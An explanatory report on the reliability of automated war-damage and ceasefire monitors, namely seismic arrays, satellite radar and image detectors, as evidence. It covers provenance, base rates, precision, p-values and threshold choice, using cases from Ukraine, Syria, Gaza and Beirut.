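# AI Monitors as Sources of Evidence: Reliability and Provenance Standards, with Armed Conflict as the Test Case

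## How automated conflict monitoring works and when its output becomes evidence

Automated conflict monitoring uses software to search images, video and sensor recordings for signs of attacks, destruction or banned weapons. Human rights groups, research institutes and peace missions use it because wars now produce far more recorded material than people can review. A monitor is an automated system that scans a stream or archive of this data and flags possible violations. Each output, such as "an explosion occurred at this spot at 04:12", is called a finding, and the recording it is based on is called the source item. Much of the material is open-source, meaning that the public can observe, request or buy it, as with online video and commercial satellite images. The rest comes from closed sensor networks or armies.

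### A seismic monitor in Ukraine

In 2022 the Norwegian research institute NORSAR ran a monitor covering north-western Ukraine. It used recordings from Malyn, about 100 kilometers north-west of Kyiv, where the Ukrainian National Data Centre operates an array of 24 seismometers some 27 kilometers across. The array belongs to the worldwide network that supports the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and its designers laid it out to detect nuclear tests more than 3,300 kilometers away. *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (Dando, Egeland and Schutte, 2025), a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, explains that NORSAR received the data through the treaty organization's center in Vienna. To detect much smaller and closer events, NORSAR reprocessed the data with a method seismologists had developed for locating very small tremors.

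The method rests on arrival times. An explosion sends waves through the ground at up to about 8 kilometers per second, and they reach each seismometer at a slightly different moment. The software goes through a grid of possible locations. For each location x and each possible start time t, it shifts every sensor's record by the time a wave from x would have needed to get there, then adds the shifted records up. In its simplest form the score is

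S(x, t) = Σᵢ fᵢ(t + τᵢ(x))

where fᵢ is the processed signal at sensor i and τᵢ(x) is the travel time from x to that sensor. If something did explode at x at time t, the peaks line up and the sum is large. If nothing did, the peaks fall in different places and the sum stays small.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor reports a case as a finding. NORSAR set a low threshold and kept it fixed. A low threshold raises recall, the share of real explosions that the monitor flags, but also lets in more false alarms. The team reduced these by filtering the signal beforehand, choosing the settings carefully, and having people screen the automated results. Between 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion, and 3 November, the system detected and located 1,282 explosions in an area of about 300 by 220 kilometers. The team published the work in *Nature*.

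NORSAR also compared its catalog with the Live Universal Awareness Map, a website that gathers media reports of conflict events using AI and manual verification. Dando and colleagues report that the two were highly consistent and that the seismic catalog included many attacks the media had missed. The agreement is good evidence that the system caught attacks journalists knew about, but weaker evidence that the extra detections were attacks, because a map made from news reports cannot confirm an attack that nobody reported. The team also had to distinguish attacks from quarry blasts. The largest explosion it could definitely tie to an attack was a missile strike on Chernihiv on 10 March 2022, with a magnitude of 1.7. Even for that strike, the estimate of explosive power covered a wide range. The lower bound was consistent with an Iskander missile carrying its largest warhead, of 700 kilograms,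 and the upper bound was too high for any known Russian conventional weapon.

Most monitors collect data, score it automatically, apply a threshold, have a person check the results, and then publish them or hand them to investigators. The scoring varies most. NORSAR's score comes from a formula that a seismologist can work through by hand, while the monitors that search images mostly use neural networks, whose scoring rules are learned from examples and are much harder to inspect.

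### Video, satellites and sound

Object detectors search video archives. Developers train a neural network on labeled pictures of one kind of object, say a cluster submunition (one of the small bombs that a cluster weapon scatters). The software pulls frames from each video, and the network draws boxes around candidate objects and scores each box. Frames with a score above the threshold go to a human reviewer, often with the highest scores first. The research project VFRAME built such detectors for cluster munitions, and their performance depends a good deal on the footage. The source items are messier than NORSAR's. A stranger filmed the clip, another may have uploaded it, and the platform probably compressed it and removed the data on when and where it was recorded.

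Change detection compares satellite images of the same place from different dates. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) describes a system built on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, that sorts changes into six categories of damage and construction. It needs construction categories because a new building is also a change. People label only the areas that changed, which reduces the work of producing training data. Because satellites pass over at intervals, the images can show only that a building was destroyed between two dates. Clouds block ordinary cameras, and radar satellites, which work through clouds, cost more and take longer. Finding no change is also poor evidence that nothing happened. Dando and colleagues note that in eastern Ukraine before 2022, observers suspected the warring parties of timing some activities for when no satellite was overhead.

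Acoustic and seismic sensors run continuously, which makes them well suited to monitoring ceasefires. Seismometers record waves in the ground, and microbarometers record infrasound, which consists of pressure waves too low in frequency for people to hear. Infrasound can travel hundreds or thousands of kilometers, depending on the weather. Microphones in the audible range can detect small-arms fire and its direction, but only at close range. A newer technique, distributed acoustic sensing, turns an ordinary fiber-optic cable into a long row of vibration sensors, sensitive enough to detect footsteps. All of these sensors have gaps in coverage. For example, existing seismic stations in north-western Ukraine generally miss hand grenades and light mortars, and coverage is even thinner in the south and east.

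### Ceasefire monitoring so far, and the plans

Few of the systems discussed in the debate about Ukraine exist yet. The largest precedent is the Special Monitoring Mission of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which worked in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022. About 700 civilian monitors covered some 15,000 square kilometers along a 420-kilometer contact line, with help from satellite images, drones and fixed cameras, some of which snipers shot out. The mission also tried short-range acoustic sensors but had limited success and stopped using them in 2020. When the two sides contradicted each other about shelling, monitors often had to drive out and examine the craters.

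A newer and much smaller case is the local truce around the Russian-occupied city of Oleshky. The parties announced it on 23 October 2026 and later extended it across the Kherson region, and it was due to run until 1 November, according to *Oleshky Evacuees Reach Ukrainian-Controlled Territory Amid Local Ceasefire as Russian Strikes Continue* (Kopaleishvili, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky afterwards told CNN that the truce had disproved the need for a buffer zone, because drones can monitor a ceasefire and supply real video of violations, according to *Зеленский сказал, как можно контролировать режим прекращения огня* (DonPress, 2026). He did not mention software that judges the footage, and the footage would come from one of the parties.

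Only proposals exist for monitoring the whole front. Peace talks were still ahead on 4 December 2026 (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026). Under a draft statement from January, the United States would lead a "ceasefire monitoring and verification mechanism" if the sides reach a deal (AFP, *US would lead Ukraine ceasefire monitoring, back multinational force*, 2026).

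The European Leadership Network's October 2025 brief proposes seven uses for seismic and acoustic monitoring. The monitoring would give basic coverage of the whole conflict zone, provide a backup if cameras are sabotaged, give early warning of renewed fighting, determine when and where attacks happened, and supply data for public maps of explosions. Fiber-optic cables would monitor borders and weapon stores, and analysts would use the recordings to reconstruct major incidents. The scheme would need new sensors in the south and east. High-quality instruments cost about $10,000 to $20,000 each, much less than the weapons they would detect.

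Dando and colleagues also argue that parties to a ceasefire would want to keep their sensors running, although states have been accused of switching theirs off under the test-ban treaty. The stations on Ukraine's side are the most likely to detect a Russian attack, so Ukraine would want them running, and the same applies to Russia. This seems right, but it gives less reason to trust the data, because a party with a strong interest in catching its adversary also has some interest in making the adversary look worse. Dando and colleagues acknowledge that a party could stage an attack on its own side and blame the other.

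*Enabling Peace* (Kemp, 2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, considers a front line of more than 1,000 kilometers with a buffer zone 15 kilometers wide. It recommends layers of equipment on land, in the air and at sea, from satellites and tethered balloons to ground sensors and buoys, all feeding a coordination center that both parties trust and can use equally. It defines monitoring as observing compliance and gathering information, and verification as assessing whether a party has complied with a specific provision, such as withdrawing its heavy weapons. Under these definitions, an automated system does the monitoring and leaves verification to a person or a commission. Kemp favors keeping human monitors, partly for the sake of local people's trust and partly because ranking sensor data above human reports could let the parties dismiss any violation that no sensor recorded.

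Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) rely more on automation in *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*. They measure the conflict line at roughly 3,300 kilometers, including borders and coast, and calculate that the staffing ratios of past peacekeeping missions would require about 330,000 peacekeepers. Since nobody will send that many, they recommend a center that merges all the data streams and uses AI to reduce the number of people who interpret them. Those people are also the human check in NORSAR's sequence, so reducing their number weakens that check if the remaining staff can no longer review each finding properly. Kemp likewise suggests using AI to synthesize the information. Neither that paper nor the European Leadership Network's brief proposes a maximum error rate for automated findings.

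### What "reliable" has to cover

"Reliable" can mean any of four things, and a finding can be reliable in three of these senses but not in the other.

1. Was the source item genuine? This is authenticity: whether an item is what it is said to be.
2. Did it stay intact between collection and use?
3. Did the software read it correctly?
4. Does the fact that the software found amount to a violation?

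For the Chernihiv strike, authenticity means the recording came from the Malyn array on 10 March 2022. Intactness means nobody altered it on the way to Vienna and Norway. A correct reading means the signal came from an explosion, at about the place and time in the catalog, and not from a quarry or a small earthquake. Whether the strike was unlawful depends on what the missile hit and why, which the waveform doesn't show.

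Each question requires different evidence. To judge whether an item is authentic and intact, investigators look to its provenance, the documented history of the item from the event, or from its creation, to its presentation. Provenance includes the chain of custody, which records who held the item after collection, when, and what they did to it. Investigators can check whether a file has changed by using a hash, a short code that software computes from the file and that in practice changes if any part of the file does. To judge whether the item was read correctly, they look to error rates. A published accuracy figure is relevant only to this last question, because a very accurate detector will find a munition in a staged video as readily as in a real one.

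Corroboration is support for a finding from a source that could not have made the same error for the same reason. In about 30 percent of cases, NORSAR's team also found the explosion's infrasound signature, which helped to narrow down the place and time. But this signature came from the same seismometers, so it supports the interpretation of the seismic signal but not the authenticity of the recordings. Anyone able to tamper with the recordings could have altered both signals. A news photograph of the crater would help to support both the interpretation and the authenticity of the recordings.

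### A destroyed building

Suppose a monitor reports that an apartment block collapsed between 3 and 15 March, the images are genuine and intact, and the software read them correctly. The cause is still unknown, because a shell, a demolition crew or a gas leak could each leave much the same rubble. If it was an attack, the images don't show who carried it out.

Showing that an attack violated the law of armed conflict requires further evidence. The law forbids attacks on civilian objects, but a building can lose that protection. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An apartment block with an artillery observer on the roof may qualify. Even then,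 the attack is unlawful if the attacker could expect civilian harm that was excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. A satellite image of the damage doesn't show what the attacker expected beforehand. To prove a war crime, a prosecutor must also prove that a particular person acted with intent and knowledge.

Writing for HonestReporting, an advocacy group that criticizes media coverage of Israel, Levy (2026) argues in *Satellite Images of Gaza Don't Explain the War on Terrorism* that satellite images of Gaza do not show Hamas's tunnels or the military context of the buildings that Israel targeted. This is true of the images, but an image that cannot rule out a military use is also no evidence that there was one. Many findings together may also reveal something that a single one cannot. If whole streets are destroyed weeks after an army has taken control of a district,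 combat becomes a less likely explanation, and investigators have a reason to ask for the orders. They would still need those orders, or witnesses, to learn why the streets were destroyed.

Violations are easier to establish from recorded facts in a ceasefire, because the parties can write simpler rules. If the agreement bans all artillery fire in a zone, a shell that lands there is a breach regardless of what it hit or what the gunner believed. If heavy weapons must stay in a depot, a sensor cable that registers a heavy vehicle leaving provides most of the evidence needed to show a violation. This requires a precise agreement. Charap and colleagues partly blame vague wording for the failure of the 2014 and 2015 Minsk ceasefire agreements, and Kemp warns that the parties must agree on what counts as a violation, since reporting every burst of small-arms fire would be untenable.

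Even when a rule is simple, it can be difficult to attribute a violation. Dando and colleagues credit seismology with helping to establish that explosives brought down the Kakhovka Dam in June 2023, and that explosions caused the leaks in the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022. These findings were valuable because they ruled out accidental causes, but they didn't identify who was responsible. The OSCE mission had no mandate to attribute responsibility, and Kemp describes how each side can quote the entries that suit it when public reports list violations without attribution.

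### From lead to conviction

How much of this has to be settled depends on how someone will use the finding. The least demanding use is as a lead, which people use only to decide where to look next. If a detector flags a video that turns out to show a drainpipe, the researcher who checks it loses a minute. A low detection threshold makes sense here, because researchers may never find a munition that the detector misses.

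A public report needs stronger evidence, since readers will treat a dot on a map as an attack that took place. Dando and colleagues want monitors to share such maps with the media, hoping that publicity will deter violations. But publicity harms whoever is blamed, rightly or wrongly, and a correction tends to reach fewer people than the first report.

Charap and colleagues want sensor data used to adjudicate and sanction ceasefire violations, and Chatham House calls it critical to build the means of punishment into the monitoring mechanism. CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?* goes furthest, proposing automatic sanctions that take effect immediately if Russia breaks the ceasefire. It would also give a trusted international body the authority to investigate. These two proposals conflict because sanctions on Russia presuppose that Russia fired, which is what sensors are worst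 at establishing. Either the sanctions wait for the investigation, or they take effect before anyone has attributed the violation. The Kyiv Independent's *West agrees to respond militarily to Russia's ceasefire violations in Ukraine* describes a plan, reported by the *Financial Times* in February 2026, under which repeated Russian violations would bring European-led forces into Ukraine with American support. Under such a plan, a mistake about who broke the ceasefire could well lead to more deaths than any wrongful conviction.

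Criminal conviction still comes last in the order because it requires the most proof. The prosecution must establish both a named person's responsibility and that person's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. The court decides separately whether it may consider a finding at all (admissibility) and, if so, how much the finding counts in its decision (weight). A judge can admit a satellite finding and then give it almost no weight.

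Courts often receive material that was collected for another purpose. Wells (2025), in *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare*, studies information that armed forces gather for targeting or self-protection and that prosecutors later use. Prosecutors have long relied on such material. At Nuremberg they relied mainly on German documents seized by Allied troops, and they screened film that military photographers had shot in the concentration camps. But soldiers may have five or ten minutes at a site, and they may leave without recording exactly where an object lay or who picked it up. Wells writes that such gaps make judges more likely to exclude the material or decline to rely on it. A monitor's findings can face the same problem. Staff who tuned a system to produce leads may not have kept the original file, the software version or the threshold, because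 they didn't need them for a lead.

Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Armed forces classify almost everything they collect, and a state that received material from an ally normally needs the ally's permission to pass it on. Security agencies may agree to share material only if the court limits what the defense can see. Such limits are hard to reconcile with a defendant's right to examine the evidence. When the evidence is a machine's finding, they could also cover details of the sensor and software that the defense would need to argue that the system made a mistake.

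## What error rates say about a single finding

Developers usually report how often a monitor got its test cases right. Someone deciding about one building needs to know how likely the monitor's finding about that building is to be correct. Calculating that probability requires the monitor's error rates and the share of real cases in the material it searches. When real cases are rare, a monitor can do very well on its tests even though most of its findings in use are wrong.

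### From error rates to precision

Suppose a monitor searches N items. The base rate b is the share of them that are real cases, such as images showing a destroyed building. The monitor flags a share r of the real cases (its recall) and wrongly flags a share f of the innocent ones (its false positive rate). It then produces r × b × N true findings and f × (1 − b) × N false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, so N cancels out:

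precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

*Monitoring war destruction from space using machine learning* (Mueller, Groeger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 100,000 satellite images, of which 1,000 show destruction. A hypothetical monitor with a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 15 percent would correctly flag 900 of those 1,000 images and falsely flag 14,850 of the other 99,000. Its precision would be 900 out of 15,750, or just under 6 percent. If the same monitor were tested on equal numbers of images with and without destruction, its precision would be 86 percent.

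Odds make the structure easier to see:

odds that a flagged case is real = [b / (1 − b)] × (r / f)

In the example, r / f is 6, so a flag raises the odds of destruction from 1:99 to 6:99. The ratio r / f measures how strong the finding is as evidence, while the base rate gives the odds before the finding. A court that hears only the monitor's recall and false positive rate can calculate r / f, but it also needs the base rate to calculate the odds of destruction.

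The arithmetic is old, but researchers studying war damage were slow to apply it. According to Mueller and colleagues, earlier studies typically tested on equal numbers of damaged and undamaged images, and nobody had explicitly reported precision for repeated scans of entire cities.

### Six Syrian cities

They did so for Syria, using 64 wartime Google Earth images of six cities and one earlier image of each city for comparison. They cut the images into patches about 32 meters on a side. The labels came from UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite analysis program, whose analysts compare images by eye and mark damaged buildings. A patch counted as destroyed if it contained at least one building UNOSAT had marked as destroyed. To label images from other dates, the team assumed that destroyed patches stayed destroyed and that intact patches had been intact earlier, because almost nobody was rebuilding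 at the time. This produced about 2.26 million labeled patches, of which 2.26 percent were destroyed. The team kept 30 percent of the locations for testing.

A neural network scored each patch by comparing it with its prewar version. Its average precision, which summarizes precision across all possible thresholds rather than at any one, was 0.86 on a test sample with equal numbers of destroyed and intact patches. At the real proportions, the same network with the same scores had an average precision of 0.24.

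The team then added a second model, which also took into account the scores of neighboring patches and of the same patch in earlier and later images. Neighbors alone raised average precision to 0.29, and neighbors and other dates together raised it to 0.43. The results varied a great deal between cities:

| City | Share of labeled patches destroyed | Average precision, network alone | Average precision, with neighbors and other dates |
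|---|---|---|---|
| Daraa | 1.00% | 4.2% | 11.7% |
| Aleppo | 1.83% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| Raqqa | 1.96% | 12.8% | 32.1% |
| Deir ez-Zor | 2.86% | 11.0% | 21.7% |
| Hama | 3.73% | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| Homs | 8.26% | 25.8% | 55.2% |

Mueller and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the base rate, and Daraa fits that explanation. Homs fits it less well, since its precision was lower than Hama's even though its share of destruction was more than twice as high. The network must also have been better at recognizing destruction in some cities than in others.

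Part of the gain from other dates comes from later images, which don't exist yet on the day of an attack, so anyone who needs an answer quickly can't get the full gain. Neighbors help because destruction in Syria was clustered, so a ruined street is a good reason to suspect that another house on it is in ruins. But part of the house's score is then evidence about the houses next door, and an investigator who cites the score and adds that the surrounding houses were also destroyed counts the same fact twice.

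The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so it doesn't change with the base rate. The Syrian system had an AUC of 0.92 but an average precision of only 0.43. The team concluded that such a system is mainly useful for passing candidates to human checkers, particularly where less than one percent of a city is destroyed. They estimated that labeling the whole dataset by hand would have cost about $200,000.

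### A radar map of Ukraine

The Syrian work used optical images with pixels about half a meter wide. Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, wanted a tool that aid organizations could run free of charge over a whole country. They used radar data from the European Sentinel-1 satellite on a grid of 10-meter pixels, so a small house fills about one pixel.

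The labels again came from UNOSAT. The team kept the 10,934 points in 18 areas of Ukraine that analysts had marked as destroyed or severely damaged, and dropped 5,614 marked as moderately damaged because the radar was less likely to register them. UNOSAT's maps show that the damage was there when the satellite took the later image, but not when it happened. The team therefore used each point twice, as undamaged in periods that ended before the invasion of 24 February 2022 and as damaged in periods that ended after UNOSAT's image. They discarded the time in between.

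For each pixel, the software compares the radar echo during a reference year, from February 2020 to February 2021, with the echo during a later three-month period. It reduces each period to seven statistics, such as the mean, maximum and standard deviation, for each of two polarizations of the signal, which gives 28 numbers per comparison. A random forest, which pools the results of 50 decision trees, turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The software does this separately for each satellite orbit, because a building looks different to radar from different angles, and then averages the scores. The team trained the model on the four areas with the most labels, including Mariupol, and tested it on the other fourteen. At each test point, they took the highest score in a three-by-three-pixel block, in case the label was slightly out of place.

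At a threshold of 0.5, precision was 67.1 percent and recall 84.6 percent. The team preferred a threshold of 0.655, which they chose to reach 90 percent precision. At that threshold, precision was 90.3 percent and recall 46.5 percent, so the monitor missed more than half of the damaged points. It wrongly flagged 22 percent of undamaged points at the lower threshold and 2.7 percent at the higher one.

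These precision figures belong to a particular mix of cases. Racek, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war*, object that the Ukrainian study doesn't report that mix, which they say makes performance comparisons "essentially invalid". But the published rates are enough to recover it. Rearranging the odds formula, with p for precision, gives

b / (1 − b) = [p / (1 − p)] × (f / r)

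At the threshold of 0.5, the odds b / (1 − b) are (0.671 / 0.329) × (0.22 / 0.846) = 0.53. At 0.655, they are (0.903 / 0.097) × (0.027 / 0.465) = 0.54. Both give a b of 0.35, so about 35 percent of the test cases were damaged. That proportion depends on how many three-month periods the test included before and after each point's damage, not on how common damage is in Ukraine.

The tool estimated that the first two years of war had damaged more than 400,000 buildings across the country, or 2.7 percent of those larger than 50 square meters. The table below applies the test's error rates to 100,000 cases, of which 2.7 percent are damaged. This calculation is an illustration that does not come from Dietrich and colleagues, and its base rate is only the tool's estimate.

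| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.655 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the published test | 67.1% | 90.3% |
| Damaged cases found, out of 2,700 | 2,284 | 1,256 |
| Damaged cases missed | 416 | 1,444 |
| False alarms | 21,406 | 2,627 |
| Precision at a base rate of 2.7% | 10% | 32% |

At the stricter threshold, findings that looked 90 percent reliable would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. Keeping precision at 90 percent with the same recall would require cutting the false positive rate from 2.7 percent to about 0.14 percent.

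This is why a low false positive rate matters more than high recall when real cases are rare. In the journal's *Peer Review File* for the Ukrainian study, the team describes a competing radar method by Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, who told them privately that it had a recall of about 60 percent and a false positive rate below 1 percent. At a base rate of 2.7 percent, those figures would give a precision of at least 62 percent. The test that produced them was easier in one respect, because it didn't keep training and test areas separate.

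### Pixels are not buildings

The 32 percent figure comes from a test on points, so it is not the precision of the published map of Ukraine, which classifies buildings. To classify a building, the software first averages the scores of all the pixels that overlap it, weighted by how much of the building each one covers. It then counts the building as damaged only if this average reached the threshold in at least one of the eight three-month periods after the invasion and in none of the four before it.

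Averaging removes many false alarms because one noisy pixel no longer determines the result, but it can also hide real damage to one corner of a large building. Excluding buildings that the monitor flagged before the invasion removes places where the signal is always unstable. But with eight periods, an intact building has eight chances of being falsely flagged. If 2.7 percent of intact buildings were falsely flagged in each period, independently, about 20 percent would be flagged at least once over two years. The tool flagged only 2.7 percent of all buildings over the whole period, so its false positive rate for buildings must be far lower than its rate for points. How much lower is unknown, as is the effect on recall.

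In general, developers should measure errors at the level of the claim. "The signal at this point changed this spring," "this building suffered severe damage within these two years" and "a quarter of this district is damaged" need three different tests. Error rates can also change in unexpected directions between levels. When Racek and colleagues assessed whole buildings instead of pixels in Beirut, precision rose from 69 to 86 percent and recall from 63 to 96 percent. In Mariupol, with thresholds carried over from Beirut, precision rose from 62 to 80 percent, but recall fell from 47 to 43 percent.

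A claim about a building also depends on the map of buildings, which can contain errors that even a perfect radar test would not catch. The Ukrainian tool takes its building outlines from public data, most of which came from another automated system. The supplement by Dietrich and colleagues shows outlines drawn around shipping containers in Odesa, boats in Zaporizhzhia and aircraft at Hostomel airport, and a shopping mall near Chernihiv with no outline at all.

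### Sound totals and unproved buildings

Dietrich and colleagues state that their method "cannot confirm damage to an individual building", but they still consider the map useful for seeing where destruction is concentrated.

Suppose a monitor flags 46.5 percent of damaged buildings and 2.7 percent of intact ones in two hypothetical districts with 10,000 buildings each. In the first district, war has damaged 3,000 buildings, and the monitor flags 1,395 of them and 189 intact ones, a total of 1,584. In the second, only 100 buildings are damaged, and the monitor flags about 47 of them and 267 intact ones, a total of 314. The totals correctly indicate that the first district is much worse off, but a flag is right 88 percent of the time in the first district and 15 percent of the time in the second.

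If the error rates are known, an analyst can even correct the totals. With F for the share of buildings flagged,

estimated share damaged = (F − f) / (r − f)

For the first district this is (0.1584 − 0.027) / (0.465 − 0.027), or 30 percent, which is exactly right. We can calculate this share without knowing which buildings make it up, because false alarms and misses partly offset each other in a total, but a false alarm about a particular house has no such offset.

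Correcting a total works only if the error rates are accurate for the place in question, and where damage is rare, small errors in those rates can change the total considerably. If the monitor still flagged 314 buildings in the second district but its true false positive rate there were 2.4 percent, the estimate would rise from 100 damaged buildings to 168. At a rate of 3.0 percent, it would fall to 32.

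Something like this seems to have happened in Ukraine. When Dietrich and colleagues compared their map with the World Bank's estimates of damage costs, the two distributions agreed fairly well in regions near the fighting. Farther away, the tool found considerably more damage than the World Bank did. They acknowledge in their replies in the *Peer Review File* that the conflict does not cause most building changes outside the battle zone, and that the model can't separate these changes from war damage. A new apartment block in a quiet city, for example, also changes the radar echo. Mapping more buildings does not average out errors of this kind.

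Agreement between damage totals is weak evidence about individual buildings. Racek and colleagues used their automated method to estimate that the war had destroyed 4.34 percent of Gaza's buildings by 29 November 2023. UNOSAT's figure for 26 November was 4.44 percent. The two could still disagree about many of the buildings, but the team could not check because UNOSAT's coordinates were too imprecise to match to building outlines. The totals later diverged. By the end of March 2024, the automated estimate was 10.69 percent, while UNOSAT's figure for 1 April was 15.43 percent.

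A finding should be judged using the local base rate of damage. In the municipality of Bakhmut, the Ukrainian tool flagged 42.6 percent of buildings. If that were the true share of damage, the test's error rates would give a precision of 93 percent there, against 32 percent at the national average. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) criticizes treating damaged buildings as rare anomalies, because after severe destruction they can outnumber intact ones. Experts should therefore use evidence other than the monitor to estimate how common damage was among similar buildings in the same area and period. Honest experts could disagree about that estimate, so they should show the court how each assumption changes the result.

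### What a p-value for each building means

Racek and colleagues use the same satellite but a different property of its signal. If nothing on the ground changes, two radar images taken 12 days apart resemble each other closely. The measure of this resemblance, called coherence, runs from 0 to 1, and it drops when a building collapses. For each pixel, the software tracks how coherence changes from one 12-day period to the next, fits a smooth trend to these changes, and estimates how much the pixel normally varies around it. It then calculates how unusual the latest drop is:

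p = Pr(R ≤ observed departure from the trend)

Here R is a random departure drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the pixel's usual spread. A small p-value means a drop this large would rarely occur if the pixel were only varying as it usually does.

To get one number per building, the software combines the p-values of its pixels in a weighted harmonic mean:

p for the building = Σ wⱼ / Σ (wⱼ / pⱼ)

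The weight wⱼ reflects how much of pixel j the building covers. Small values dominate this kind of mean. Two equally weighted pixels with p-values of 0.001 and 0.5 give a building value of about 0.002, which makes sense if a shell has destroyed only one wing. The method needs no labeled examples, so it can start in the first days of a war. It can detect destruction in the first image taken after the damage occurs.

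A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the building is intact, so it can't also be the probability of that assumption. A p-value of 0.01 therefore doesn't mean there is a 1 percent chance that the building is intact. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts that reading first in its list of 25 misinterpretations. The p-value corresponds to the false positive rate in the precision formula, which also requires the base rate.

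Suppose an attack has destroyed 10 of a town's 10,000 buildings. Assume that the p-values are exactly right and that all 10 destroyed buildings have a value of 0.01 or less. About 1 percent of the 9,990 intact buildings, or 100, will also have such a value by chance. Of the 110 buildings at or below the cutoff, 91 percent are therefore intact.

As Greenland and colleagues explain, a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, so a small one doesn't show which assumption failed. The building may have collapsed, but the cause may also be snow or repairs, both of which Racek and colleagues name as sources of false positives. They also found that large departures were more common than a normal distribution predicts, and attributed these to outliers. If some of the outliers have causes other than damage, intact buildings will have p-values below a cutoff of 0.01 more than 1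 percent of the time.

LMU's press release, *Using public satellite imagery* (2026), correctly explains that p-values quantify deviations from a normal pattern. But the paper's abstract calls them a "probability measure for the likelihood of destruction", which a lawyer could easily misread as the probability that the building was destroyed.

The random forest score from the Ukrainian tool invites a similar mistake. Dietrich and colleagues trained the model on balanced data, with damaged and undamaged cases about equally common. Even if a score of 0.655 meant a 65.5 percent chance of damage in such data, the same score would mean only about a 5 percent chance at a base rate of 2.7 percent. (The 32 percent in the table is higher because it covers every case at or above the threshold, including those with much stronger signals.)

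The Beirut results illustrate how the reliability of a building-level flag depends on the amount of destruction. In the 12-day period that included the harbor explosion of 4 August 2020, the software flagged 361 of 6,915 buildings. In other periods it flagged about 11 on average, some of them probably because of construction or repairs. If the usual number of false alarms also occurred in the explosion period, about 97 percent of its flags were right. In a quiet period, with the same software and threshold, all of the flags were wrong. Over a year, 11 false alarms every 12 days would add up to nearly as many flags as the explosion produced. Racek and colleagues therefore recommend the method for rapid assessments of large-scale destruction, but advise against using it to find a few destroyed buildings scattered across a wide area. Violations of a mostly successful ceasefire would produce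 roughly that scattered pattern.

### Choosing a threshold for the use

The right threshold depends on what a false alarm and a miss each cost. Let q be the probability that a case is real, given its score and the base rate. Reporting it makes sense when the expected cost of staying silent is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, which means when

q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

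When a finding serves only as a lead to investigate, missing a real case might be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the monitor should then report anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being real. If a finding would trigger sanctions or a military response, a false alarm may be the worse mistake, and the required probability could be well above 90 percent. For an isolated building in a quiet area, none of the monitors described here comes near that probability at any threshold, so the finding needs support from independent sources before anyone acts on it.

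The table for Ukraine shows that lowering the threshold from 0.655 to 0.5, which makes detection more sensitive, finds 1,028 more damaged cases but adds 18,779 false alarms, or about 18 for each extra case found. A team with recent high-resolution images and enough analysts to check the flags might accept that, but a newspaper that publishes the flags directly should not. *The Economist* used a simpler radar test, from *Open Access Battle Damage Detection* (2024) by Ollie Ballinger, to assess building damage across all of Ukraine. These methods work best for overall assessments of this kind.

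Dietrich and colleagues let users set the threshold with a slider. They suggest a higher value for broad statistics and a lower one for finding individual damage that others have overlooked. The lower value makes sense even though claims about individual buildings need the most certainty, because the team expects a person to treat each flag as a lead and check it.

According to the *Peer Review File*, they first chose their default threshold using a combined score that favors precision over recall. After a reviewer asked why they had chosen that weighting, they switched to a target of 90 percent precision, which they called more transparent. The new target is easier to understand but also easier to misuse, because precision is 90 percent only where about a third of the cases are damaged. It would have been safer to show a false positive rate beside the slider, with a box for the user's own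 base rate.

Studies in this field still commonly report combined scores, usually F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Changes in Gaza* reports an F1 of 76.85 percent for building damage and 45.21 percent for new buildings. F1 doesn't show whether the errors are misses or false alarms, and it changes with the base rate because precision does. It can also fall as findings become more trustworthy. In the Ukrainian test, F1 was 74.9 percent at the threshold of 0.5 and works out to about 61 percent at 0.655, where each flag was much more likely to be right.

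Misses deserve more attention than they usually get because they are harder to notice than false alarms. Someone who lives in a wrongly flagged building may complain about a public map, but a damaged building that was missed looks the same on the map as an intact one. The share of unflagged buildings that are damaged again depends on the base rate. With the Ukrainian error rates at the stricter threshold, it would be only 1.5 percent if 2.7 percent of all buildings were damaged, but 29 percent if 42.6 percent were, as in Bakhmut. An army accused of shelling a particular house in Bakhmut would therefore prove very little by showing that the map didn't flag it.

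Misses are also unevenly distributed. The Ukrainian tool leaves out buildings of 50 square meters or less, which excludes about 11.5 million of the country's 26.5 million mapped buildings, and its developers did not train it to detect moderate damage. A village of small houses could be badly damaged and hardly appear in the results. Human reviewers who remove false alarms from the list of flagged buildings won't find the damaged buildings missing from it. To estimate how many are missing, someone has to examine a random sample of the cases the monitor did not flag.

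## Testing a monitor under the conditions where it is used

An error rate describes performance on the material used in the test. A landmine detector that finds 90 percent of mines in photographs of a mown lawn may find 20 percent in an overgrown orchard, and anyone deciding whether to walk through the orchard needs the figure for the orchard.

Validation means checking that a system does a particular job well enough under the conditions in which people will use it. The word can mislead outsiders, because machine-learning developers also use "validation set" for the images they use while building a model, for instance to decide when to stop training. A high score "against validation data" may therefore come from images that developers used to build the detector.

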